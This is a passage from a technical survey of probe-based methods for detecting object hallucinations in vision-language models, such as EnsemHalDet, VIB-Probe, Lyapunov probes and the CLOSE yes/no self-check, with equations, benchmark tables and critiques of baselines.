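These results concern text models given prepared pairs, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. In a VLM, mentioning a bottle that isn't in the image might shift the hidden state in a different direction from naming the wrong colour, which would give a nonlinear classifier more room to improve on a linear one. Repeating the decomposition on a VLM's own captions would test this.

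### Separate detectors, then a vote

The full EnsemHalDet system combines hidden states with attention outputs, the vectors that individual attention heads compute before the layer mixes them into the hidden state. Miyazato and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. They average each layer's hidden states, and each head's outputs, over all the tokens of the answer. PCA then shortens the hidden states.
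2. They train a separate logistic regression on every layer and every head. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has 40 layers of 32 heads each, which makes 40 hidden-state detectors and 1,280 attention detectors.
3. They rank the detectors on half of the validation set and keep the best 10 for hidden states and the best 30 for attention.
4. On the other half, they add detectors one at a time, always taking the one that raises the AUROC most. They stop at ten, or earlier if no detector helps.
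5. A final logistic regression takes the scores of the chosen detectors and produces one probability.

The fair baseline is the best single-layer probe with PCA. Adding other layers, or layers and heads, changes the AUROC as follows:

| Dataset and model | One layer | Several layers | Layers and heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
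| CRAG-MM, Pixtral | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

On average, combining several layers adds 0.011 and combining layers with heads adds 0.004. The standard deviations over five runs range from 0.012 to 0.062, and the MMMU-Pro test set has only about 173 questions, so gains of this size could be due to chance. Combining helps more when attention outputs are the only input, where it adds 0.03 to 0.07 in five of six cases, but the combined attention detectors still only roughly match a single hidden-state probe.

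The selection procedure uses little data. The VLMs answered roughly 80% to 84% of the questions incorrectly, so each half of the CRAG-MM validation set has only about 30 to 40 correct answers. With so few correct answers and over a thousand candidate heads, some heads will rank highly by luck. That may explain why adding heads to the layers often makes the result worse.

The system is also slow. Generating an answer took 2.5 seconds without a detector, 4.6 seconds with the hidden-state ensemble, and 5.2 seconds with the mixed one. Collecting the vectors takes nearly all the extra time, and the classifiers need less than a millisecond. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a better implementation could probably reduce the delay.

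### VIB-Probe

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the outputs of all the heads into one neural network instead of training a detector for each head. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers, so the input for one token has 131,072 numbers. The network's first layer alone has about 134 million weights, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression on a hidden state. The network compresses the input to a vector z of 256 numbers, and a linear classifier on z gives the probability of hallucination.

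To limit overfitting, Zhang and colleagues use a variational information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information that z carries about the input. For each entry of z, the network computes a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, it adds random noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

z = μ + σε

At test time it uses z = μ. The loss for one example is

loss = prediction loss + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

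The prediction loss is the same as for logistic regression. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of z and a standard normal distribution. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the sum, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the example. Moving μ to 2 adds 2, and reducing σ to 0.1 adds 1.8. The sum is multiplied by β, which is at most 0.0003, so training favors keeping information only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than this weighted penalty.

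Zhang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their simple baseline was a linear or small neural probe on the last layer's hidden state. They also compared their method with DHCP, a trained classifier on attention patterns. The AUROCs, averaged over the four models, are:

| Benchmark | Last-layer probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
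| AMBER | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect (human-marked captions) | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| COCO captions | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

VIB-Probe scores 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the last-layer probe, but only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than DHCP. On COCO captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last-layer probe is slightly ahead, at 0.771 versus 0.768. A probe on a well-chosen middle layer would be a stricter baseline and might reduce the gains.

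VIB-Probe's lead over the last-layer probe is larger on altered images. When Zhang and colleagues rotated or blurred the test images or changed their brightness, VIB-Probe's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE fell from 0.965 to 0.888, while the last-layer probe's fell from 0.947 to 0.769.

The penalty appears to matter more than the additional input. On M-HalDetect, removing it lowered VIB-Probe's AUPRC from 0.82 to 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last-layer probe, a small probe on a single vector, scored 0.70 and 0.71 on the same data, so without the penalty, using every attention head gave about the same performance. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same bottleneck on a single hidden state, or an L2-regularised linear classifier on the attention outputs, so it is unclear whether the larger input is necessary.

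In most of these tests, the VLM was also reading text it had not written. For POPE and AMBER, the researchers supplied both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all the COCO captions, including those the other three models read, and InstructBLIP wrote the M-HalDetect captions. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a probe detects a mismatch between an image and text supplied to the model. Probes may score differently on the hidden states a model computes while making its own mistakes.

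### Lyapunov probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, draw on stability theory, which studies whether a system returns to its resting state after a small push. They hypothesise that correct answers come from stable regions of hidden-state space, where a small change makes no difference, and that hallucinations mostly come from the unstable boundaries between what a model knows and does not know.

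Their probe reads hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer. A small transformer combines them, and further layers turn the result into a score. The probe also receives a number δ that says how strongly the researchers have disturbed the input:

δ = 1 − cos(h, h′)

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the disturbed one, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The disturbances include replacing or inserting words, adding noise to the hidden states and, for VLMs, adding noise to the image.

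Luan and colleagues score how likely an answer is to be correct, and require this score to fall as δ grows. Written as a hallucination risk r, the same requirement makes the score rise:

loss = prediction loss at δ = 0 + λ · average of max(0, −∂r/∂δ)

The derivative ∂r/∂δ is the rate at which the risk changes with the disturbance. If the risk rises, the second term is 0. If it falls, the term penalises the probe in proportion to the slope. Training starts with the prediction loss alone, then gradually increases λ.

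Luan and colleagues compared this probe with a standard supervised probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their AUPRCs use correct answers as the positive class and cannot be converted to the usual convention without the individual scores.

| Benchmark | LLaVA, standard | LLaVA, Lyapunov | Qwen, standard | Qwen, Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| TextVQA | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.970 |
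| VizWiz | 0.770 | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| MME | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.976 |

The reported average gain is 2.1%, but LLaVA on VizWiz accounts for more than a third of it, and the other seven gains average about 1.4 percentage points. Random guessing here gets an AUPRC equal to the share of correct answers, so an AUPRC of 0.99 does not mean the probe finds nearly all the hallucinations.

The VLM comparison changes the stability term, the number of layers and the classifier at once. Luan and colleagues tested these changes separately only in text models, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Removing the stability term lowered the AUPRC by 3.0 to 5.3 points in four models, and using one layer instead of several lowered it by 1.9 to 5.8 points. The average drop was about the same for both changes.

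This does not confirm the hypothesis about stable knowledge. Luan and colleagues show that their probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, while a standard probe's confidence fluctuates. But their probe is trained to behave this way and receives δ as an input, so it can meet the training objective by lowering its confidence as δ increases, without detecting any instability in the hidden state. Leaving out the disturbed training examples changed the AUPRC by less than 0.7 points in three of the four text models, but lowered it by 4.1 points in the fourth. The stability term may therefore help mainly as another form of regularisation.

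### Subtracting the state without the image

All the inputs so far mix information from the picture with information from the text. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, try to separate the two by running LLaVA-1.5-7B over each caption twice, once with the image and once without it. They then subtract one final-layer state from the other at every token:

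Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

Both passes contain the same words in the same order, so much of what the state encodes about grammar, the preceding text and the position in the caption should be similar and largely cancel, leaving the effect of the image. If a model writes "bottle" because bottles often stand near cups, the image should change the state less at that word than at "chair", which names an object in the image.

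For training, Sun and colleagues generated captions for 2,000 images and labelled them automatically. A language model listed the objects in each caption, and three object detectors searched for them in the image. If the detectors didn't find an object, every token in its sentence was labelled "hallucinated", but any phrase containing an object they did find was then changed back to "grounded". Phrases are separated by commas, so in "A bottle and a book lie on the floor", finding the floor would make the whole sentence count as grounded, even if the bottle was missing. The detectors were also only 75% accurate on a balanced test set.

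The researchers trained the same small neural network on three inputs. The results for hallucinated tokens were:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without the image | 0.668 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| State with the image | 0.689 | 0.635 | 0.661 |
| Difference | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.717 |

A classifier that never receives the image does much better than flagging every token, which would give an F1 of about 0.42. Sun and colleagues suggest that it learns where in a caption hallucinations tend to occur. The wording can also help, since the model wrote the caption with the image as input. Adding the image improves the F1 by only 0.023, while taking the difference improves it by another 0.056. This supports the idea that subtraction makes the image's contribution easier to detect. Giving the classifier both states would show whether it can learn a better combination than subtraction.

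The scores probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new images. The training, validation and test sets hold 124,234, 41,411 and 41,413 tokens, almost exactly 60%, 20% and 20% of the total, which suggests a random split by token instead of by image. Tokens from the same sentence could then be in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could score well partly by matching sentences it was trained on.

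A small difference between the passes can also occur when the description is correct. If a photograph shows a plate on a dining table, the model may predict a plate from the text alone, and the image then changes little. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such correct but predictable descriptions.

The extra pass does not need the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576, but it still runs the entire decoder. Scoring each token as soon as the model writes it would require two decoder steps per token instead of one. Sun and colleagues avoid this by waiting for a complete sentence, whose tokens the model can process in parallel. Their decoding method works as follows:

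1. The model takes the K most probable first tokens of the next sentence and completes each one greedily, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The classifier scores every token in each candidate sentence, using one pass with the image and one without.
3. The system adds the candidate with the smallest share of flagged tokens to the caption, then continues with the next sentence.
4. When a candidate reaches the end of the caption, the system deletes every chosen sentence in which the share of flagged tokens exceeds a threshold.

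On 500 COCO images, greedy decoding and three settings with K = 1 gave these results. Recall here is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention.

| Sentences deleted | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentions | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 47.2% | 13.6% | 79.5% | 88.9 |
| Over 50% flagged | 34.0% | 9.9% | 73.8% | 76.6 |
| Over 30% flagged | 22.2% | 7.1% | 66.3% | 62.6 |
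| Over 20% flagged | 16.2% | 5.3% | 61.1% | 54.5 |

The middle threshold cuts hallucination by about half on both measures, but the captions also become 30% shorter and mention fewer real objects. Using three candidates instead of one raised recall only slightly, from 66.3% to 68.2% at that threshold. Because invented objects tend to appear late, stopping each caption earlier would also reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues do not compare their method with captions cut to the same length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the classifier rather than from shorter captions. The system also deletes sentences only after the caption is finished, so a hallucinated sentence can still influence everything the model writes after it.

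### Probes that mark spans

SHROOM-Visions is a harder task because systems must mark the exact characters that are wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five VLMs wrote most of the responses, and people wrote 1,600 with deliberate errors. Systems give each character a probability of being hallucinated and assign each marked span one of five error types. Several of the 27 teams used frozen hidden states, with designs ranging from a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B to classifiers on models with over 30 billion parameters.

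*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* compares probes with judge models on the same data. The team built its probes on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B and extended them in stages. It first added small transformer layers so that each token's representation could draw on the surrounding tokens, since errors usually cover several words. Replacing the linear classifier on top with a two-layer network helped only a little. Giving the probe direct access to the hidden states at the image positions, averaged down to a smaller set of vectors, helped much more. Using more than 256 of these vectors brought little further benefit.

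The final probes also take as input how much each layer changed the hidden state, and they average over all layers with learned weights. The "multi-stage" version also predicts whether the response contains any hallucination and whether each token is hallucinated, then multiplies its error-type predictions by both probabilities.

The alternative was a committee of five VLM judges, four of them fine-tuned for the task, which inserted tags around the spans they considered unsupported. The committee marked a character if at least two judges did. The table shows averages over the four languages on held-out data:

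| System | Correlation | Correlation by type | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.505 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| Best single judge (fine-tuned Gemma-4) | 0.474 | 0.410 | 0.426 |
| Multi-stage probe, 8B | 0.446 | 0.349 | 0.416 |
| Multi-stage probe, 4B | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.410 |
| Multi-layer probe, 8B | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.410 |
| Multi-layer probe, 4B | 0.436 | 0.343 | 0.405 |

Correlation compares two rankings of the characters, one by the system's probabilities and one by the share of annotators who marked each character. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If each marks ten characters and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

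The 8B multi-stage probe ranks in the middle of the five individual judges on correlation and overlap, but beats only one of them at naming the type of error. The committee is clearly better on all three measures, but it requires five passes through large models, while the probe needs one pass through an 8B model and a small classifier. Adding the probes to the committee did not improve it overall because they tended to make the same errors as the judges.

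The four probes score almost the same despite their different designs and a doubling of model size. The team concludes that performance depends more on the activations than on the probe's architecture, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in text models. However, all four probes have transformer layers and read every layer of the VLM, so the comparison does not show how much worse a plain logistic regression would score.

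Before the VLM read each response, the team gave it a system prompt telling it to act as a hallucination detector and identify unsupported spans. The probes therefore used hidden states from a model that was checking finished text under instruction, and the prompt may account for some of their success.

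## Probing the model while it checks its own claim

A VLM that has written "A bottle and a book lie on the floor" can also answer a direct question about the same picture, such as "Is there a bottle in this image?" Its answer sometimes contradicts its caption, which makes the question useful for finding hallucinations. The check takes two steps:

1. The VLM writes a caption, and a script picks out the object words.
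2. For each object, the VLM receives the image with a yes/no question. A detector reads the probability of "yes", the hidden state at the answer position, or both.

The answer position is the last position of the prompt, from which the model picks "yes" or "no". Kogilathota and colleagues' pre-generation probes read the same position, but in their setup there was no particular claim to check. Here the question names an object the model has already mentioned. The questions differ only in the object they name, whereas hidden states inside a caption also vary with the grammar and the preceding text.

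The extra computation is modest because the questions are short. Wang and Lai store the model's computations for the image and reuse them for each question. On COCO, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs about 3.5 questions per image.

### Why the question leaves out the caption

If the prompt includes the caption, a statement that there is a bottle comes just before the question of whether there is one. Wang and Lai tested the effect of this by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B every question twice, once with only the image and once with the image and the caption up to the mention. Adding the caption raised the share of hallucinated objects that got a "yes" by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, but changed the share for real objects by at most 2 points. The AUROC of the answers fell by 0.006 to 0.027.

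The effect is real but small. Of the hallucinations that the models denied without the caption, only 14% to 24% turned into a "yes" with it. The models still denied most of these objects with their own caption in the prompt, so the written text can't be the main reason for these errors. Wang and Lai point out, however, that adding the caption also changes the dialogue format.

### The yes probability as a baseline

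To get a score from the answer, Wang and Lai compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(yes) = p("Yes" or "yes") / [p("Yes" or "yes") + p("No" or "no")]

The risk score is 1 − P(yes). If the spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.3 and those of "no" have 0.6, P(yes) is 0.33 and the risk is 0.67. This score needs no training, and it is already a strong detector:

| Model and dataset | Own hallucinations denied | AUROC |
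|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 62% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 58% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 62% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 44% | 0.95 |

A denial here means P(yes) below 0.5. The denial rate for real objects was only 1% to 9% across these two models and two other Qwen models.

The model's confidence while it writes is much less informative. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, combined the probability of the object word, the entropy and the gap between the two most probable words, and got an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.73. *TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that real and hallucinated object words separate clearly in the last layer's hidden states but not by their probabilities. One reason is that a word's probability depends on more than the picture. "Bottle" can have a low probability because "vase" and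 "jar" would fit as well, or a high one because "bottle" often follows "cup" in a sentence. With the yes/no question, the model doesn't have to choose a word for the object.

A probe that outperforms the word's probability has therefore beaten only a weak baseline drawn from the model's output. It should be compared with the self-asked P(yes), especially if the probe also needs an extra pass. Detectors that use signals recorded while the model writes can compete with P(yes) if they are trained on labeled data. Yang and colleagues trained a sparse logistic regression on the confidence values and on attention to the image and to the start of the text, and reached AUROCs of 0.927 to 0.939 on six model configurations. Wang and Lai tested different models and mentions, so the small difference in results doesn't show which approach is better.

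P(yes) is harder to use than its AUROC suggests, because its scale differs between models. To refuse the riskiest 35% of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's P(yes) is so close to 1 for 55% of the AMBER mentions that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A system that tries to refuse half of the mentions then refuses 91% of them, because it cannot separate the ties. With double precision, it refuses 49.5%. Leaving on Qwen3.5-9B's thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before it answers, also lowers the AUROC of P(yes) from at least 0.93 to about 0.80.

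### What hidden states add

Asking the question leaves 38% to 56% of the hallucinations with a "yes". Wang and Lai try to catch these with a linear probe, which they call the scorer. It reads the state at the object word's first token, not at the answer position. CLOSE, their full system, combines this score with P(yes). The AUROCs on 1,000 COCO development images are:

| Model | Scorer | P(yes) | Both |
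|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

The scorer alone does worse than P(yes) on every model, and adding it to P(yes) gains only 0.009 to 0.023. With AMBER included, P(yes) scores 0.90 to 0.95, and the two together score 0.92 to 0.96.

The gain is much larger among mentions with a similar P(yes). Wang and Lai sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO mentions into bins by P(yes). Within the bins, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 for P(yes) alone and from 0.65 to 0.86 with the hidden states.

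Both results can be true because most pairs of hallucinated and real mentions do not fall in the same bin. Suppose there are 100 hallucinated and 400 grounded mentions in two bins. The bin with low P(yes) has 80 hallucinated and 20 grounded mentions, and the bin with high P(yes) has 20 hallucinated and 380 grounded ones. That makes 40,000 pairs:

| Hallucinated mention | Grounded mention | Pairs | Ranked correctly by P(yes) |
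|---|---|---|---|
| Low bin | High bin | 30,400 | All |
| High bin | Low bin | 400 | None |
| Same bin | Same bin | 9,200 | 60% |

The overall AUROC is (30,400 + 0.6 × 9,200) / 40,000 = 0.90. If hidden states raise the AUROC within the bins from 0.60 to 0.75, the overall AUROC rises only to 0.93, because more than three-quarters of the pairs are unchanged.

Hidden states can thus be very useful for one group of mentions without changing the total much. The most important group is hallucinations that got a "yes", meaning a P(yes) of at least 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, the scorer ranked 68% to 82% of these among the riskiest 35% of all mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that got a "yes".

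The correction changed only 4.5% to 10.6% of decisions when Wang and Lai compared P(yes) with the combined score at the same number of refusals. They set refusals at 50% of mentions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 35% for the Qwen models. On COCO, the combined score let through 22 fewer hallucinations across all four models (95% interval 6 to 39), while Qwen3-VL-8B alone had 651 hallucinated mentions on those images. On AMBER it let through 8 fewer, which could be chance.

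### Four signals in place of labels

Wang and Lai derive the scorer's pseudo-labels from four signals:

- **Image dependence** compares the hidden state at the word with the state for the same text and a plain grey image. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two. A low value is suspicious because the picture made little difference.
- **Novelty** is the negative of the average cosine similarity to the ten most similar mentions in other images. A high value means that the hidden state is unusual.
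- **Visual drift** measures how much of a hidden state lies along the six main directions of this image's own token states. The signal is that share just before the caption starts minus the share just before the object word, so a high value means that the state has moved away from the image.
- **Hesitation** is the entropy of the next-word probabilities that a late layer would give, divided by its maximum.

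None of these works everywhere. On COCO, visual drift has an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.51 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while novelty has 0.53 and 0.71. Novelty also tends to flag rare objects. In the AMBER test runs, categories with at most five mentions made up 5% to 8% of all mentions but 29% to 50% of those that novelty ranked as most suspicious, and over half of these rare objects were in the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual drift hardly separates real from invented objects at similar positions in the caption, so most of its apparent success comes from rising as the caption gets longer.

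Adding up the ranks of the four signals dilutes such biases. The riskiest 12.5% and the safest 50% of mentions by this sum get the first pseudo-labels. After training on these, the scorer helps to choose its own next labels. In each of ten further rounds, Wang and Lai rank the mentions again by

0.8 × scorer's rank + 0.2 × signals' rank

where ranks run from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest), and train a new scorer on the new extremes. Suppose the signals rank a correctly named but rare object at 0.95, so it starts with the label "hallucinated". If the scorer ranks it at only 0.60, its combined value is 0.67. That is probably too low for the top 12.5%, so the next scorer trains without the wrong label. The fixed 20% weight on the signals keeps the scorer from drifting away from them entirely.

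Most of the improvement comes from the initial training. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO, the signals alone have an AUROC of 0.78 and the finished scorer has 0.905. Averaged over the four models, the repeated rounds raise AUROC by only 0.013 on COCO and 0.006 on AMBER. A probe can outperform the signals used to label its training data because it learns patterns shared by many suspicious mentions, and labelling errors that follow no pattern partly cancel out.

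Wang and Lai report that the scorer reaches 90% to 94% of the AUROC of a linear probe trained on real labels at the same layers, which lie near the middle of each model. These percentages overstate how close the scorer comes to the labelled probe, because random guessing would already reach more than half of the labelled probe's AUROC. The labelled probe has an AUROC of 0.919 on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ninety percent of that is 0.827, which is 78% of the labelled probe's margin over guessing, and 94% is 0.864, or 87% of the margin. This is still a good result for a probe trained without labels.

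### Combining the two scores by rank

P(yes) and the scorer's output have different scales, so Wang and Lai convert both to ranks among the mentions that the system has already processed. The combined risk is

r = 0.7 × R(1 − P(yes)) + 0.3 × R(scorer)

where R(x) is the share of stored mentions with a lower value. Suppose a bottle and a chair both get a P(yes) that is riskier than 60% of the stored mentions. With the question alone, a system that refuses the riskiest 35% would keep both. If the scorer ranks the bottle at 0.95 and the chair at 0.20, their combined risks are 0.705 and 0.48. A threshold of 0.65 would then refuse the bottle and keep the chair.

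The system sets the threshold so that the chosen share of stored mentions exceeds it, and updates it every ten images. Using ranks makes this step insensitive to how confident a particular model is. Replacing ranks with raw probabilities lowered the AUROC by up to 0.026. The exact weights matter less. Any weight on the question between 0.6 and 0.8 gave an average within 0.003 of the result for 0.7.

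### What refusing objects costs

CLOSE applies the check during generation. When it refuses an object, it goes back to just before the word, bans the object's names and lets the model continue. Models often name the same object in another form ("bowels" for "bowl" in one caption), so CLOSE also looks for misspellings, synonyms and split words. If the model keeps naming refused objects, CLOSE ends or deletes the sentence.

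The original captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B for 500 COCO test images contained 431 hallucinated and 1,232 real objects. Wang and Lai report these results for two refusal rates:

| Share refused | Score used | Hallucinations left | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Scorer | 223 | 90 |
| 20% | P(yes) | 210 | 76 |
| 20% | Both | 183 | 50 |
| 50% | Scorer | 35 | 432 |
| 50% | P(yes) | 23 | 425 |
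| 50% | Both | 19 | 412 |

At a 20% refusal rate, the combined score removes 248 hallucinations, about five for each real object lost. The captions also gain 16 real objects missing from the originals. Raising the rate to 50% removes 164 more hallucinations but loses 362 more real objects, about two for each hallucination. Refusing half of the mentions must remove many real objects, because only about a quarter of the original mentions were hallucinated. The share of captions with a hallucinated object falls from 50% to 29% at the 20% rate and to 3.6% at the 50% rate.

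Hidden states help most at the 20% rate, where using them leaves 27 fewer hallucinations and keeps 26 more real objects than using P(yes) alone. At 50%, P(yes) alone already removes nearly all hallucinations, and the scorer removes only four more. At the 20% rate, the whole system took 18% longer than ordinary captioning, while asking the question alone took 14% longer.

Captions were 4% shorter at the 20% rate and 19% shorter at 50%, which does not fully explain these reductions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, refusing 35% cut hallucinations from 440 to 137 and removed 189 of the 1,212 real objects, but shortened the captions by only 3%. Of the remaining 137 hallucinations, 123 are CHAIR miscounts.

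More seriously, the system checks only the words on its list. On 500 AMBER images, checking only the official vocabulary raised the number of invented objects outside that vocabulary from 153 to 210 in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions. This happened because the model replaced some refused objects with others that the system did not check. With a list of 21,451 nouns from the dictionary WordNet, total hallucinations, inside and outside the official vocabulary, fell from 312 to 9, but the captions mentioned 24% fewer real objects.

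Yang and colleagues built a similar system that also goes back and bans a word, but it uses their attention detector, trained on labelled data, instead of a question. On AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B, both systems mention about the same share of the objects in the pictures (50.8% for theirs and 50.3% for CLOSE at the 20% rate). On average, 4.4% of the objects in their captions are invented, compared with 2.2% for CLOSE. The comparison somewhat favours CLOSE because it started from 100 unlabelled images from the AMBER test set and kept adapting during the test, while Yang and colleagues fitted their detector to COCO captions.

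### Probes at the answer position

CLOSE uses only the probability from its yes/no question. *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)* describes a probe that reads the hidden states behind the answer. This source is a model card, the description published with a downloadable model, by the developer pbcong. No paper appears to accompany the probe, so all its results are the developer's own.

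The question is "Is at least one bottle visible in this image? Answer yes or no." The probe uses LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states at the answer position, taken from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32. From each state, it subtracts the same layer's state for the question without the image, much as Sun and colleagues did for captions.

A separate small neural network turns each of the five differences into a probability of hallucination, and the probe averages the five probabilities. The final score is the average of this result over three copies of the probe trained with different random seeds.

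The card lists one extra pass per object, but the subtraction requires a second pass without the image. The state without the image depends only on the object's name, so a system can compute it once for each of COCO's 80 categories and store it instead of repeating the pass. The subtraction therefore shifts every bottle's state by the same vector. With a linear probe, this could change how bottles rank against chairs, but not how they rank against each other.

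The training data consist of 202,000 pairs of an image and an object that LLaVA-1.5-7B named in its caption, from 50,405 COCO images, with labels from COCO's annotations. The test set has 7,548 pairs from other images. *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B (hallucination detection)* reports the same experiment with a larger model reading the same pairs. Average precision (AP) is the stepwise AUPRC:

| Detector | AP |
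|---|---|
| Probe that reads the 7B model during writing | 0.781 |
| 7B model's own yes/no answer | 0.718 |
| 13B model's own yes/no answer | 0.740 |
| Judge with 122 billion parameters | 0.826 |
| Verify probe, 7B | 0.876 |
| Verify probe, 13B | 0.883 |

The 7B probe outscores the much larger judge by 0.049, with an interval of 0.030 to 0.069. It outscores its own model's answer by 0.158, and the developer attributes this difference entirely to reading hidden states instead of outputs.

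That explanation leaves out two other advantages the probe had over the yes/no answer: 202,000 labelled examples and a comparison with the image-free state. From the labels, the probe could learn which objects LLaVA often invents and how COCO's annotators treat doubtful cases. The judge apparently had no such training. The cards also give an AUROC "within word", which presumably compares only mentions of the same object. By this measure, the 7B probe scores 0.937 and the judge 0.930, so much of the probe's lead in AP may come from having learned to rank some kinds of object above others.

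A fairer baseline would be a small classifier that takes the object's name and P(yes) with and without the image, and trains on the same 202,000 pairs. If it scored close to 0.876, the hidden states would add little.

There is independent evidence that a VLM's answer can miss information that its hidden states contain. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. When a model was wrong, they probed its image tokens for evidence of the object and of the correct answer. They found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

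Because a probe can report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculate a lower bound. They make the relevant part of the picture harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measure how often the probe then finds no evidence:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (no evidence found, original) / (no evidence found, degraded)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors on the original images. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% on the degraded images. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probe would find no evidence at least as often on images that truly lack it as on the degraded ones.

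The result explains how a probe could outperform the model's answer, but it does not show that the verify probes do so for this reason. Veikherman and colleagues' probes receive the object's location from human annotations, while the VLM has to find the object itself. The errors in their study also concern visible properties of objects that are present, whereas the picture contains no evidence of an invented bottle.

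The 13B probe's AP is only 0.007 higher than the 7B probe's, although its model is nearly twice as large. The 13B probe also uses hidden states from a model that did not write the captions. Since the question contains only an object's name, the same probe could check objects named by any VLM, including a closed one. Its accuracy would then depend on whether that VLM hallucinates similar objects.

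## Testing whether the probe relies on the image

A detector can separate invented objects from real ones fairly well without using the picture. VLMs make more mistakes late in a caption, so a rule that treats later words as riskier will often be right. In the example caption, the two invented objects, "bottle" and "book", are named last, so this rule would rank all six mentions correctly. The rule would give the same scores if the photograph showed a bottle and a book on the floor but no man.

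Chen and colleagues at Princeton used this rule as a baseline for the seven training-free scores they tested, scoring each object by the position of its first token in the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions for 5,000 COCO images, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.834 for the best of the seven scores. Dividing the position by the caption's length raised the baseline's AUROC to 0.846, higher than any of the seven, but a system can compute this only after the caption is finished.

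The comparison looks different on other models and on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs:

| Model | COCO, position | COCO, best score | Objects365, position | Objects365, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.746 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.840 | 0.729 | 0.754 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.568 | 0.715 |
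| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.802 | 0.562 | 0.716 |

Position nearly matches the best score on the first three models, but these are all built on the same language model, Vicuna. It falls behind on the other three, especially on Objects365. The gap does not consistently grow with newer models, since position scores 0.783 on Qwen3.5-9B's COCO captions, where the best score is 0.797.

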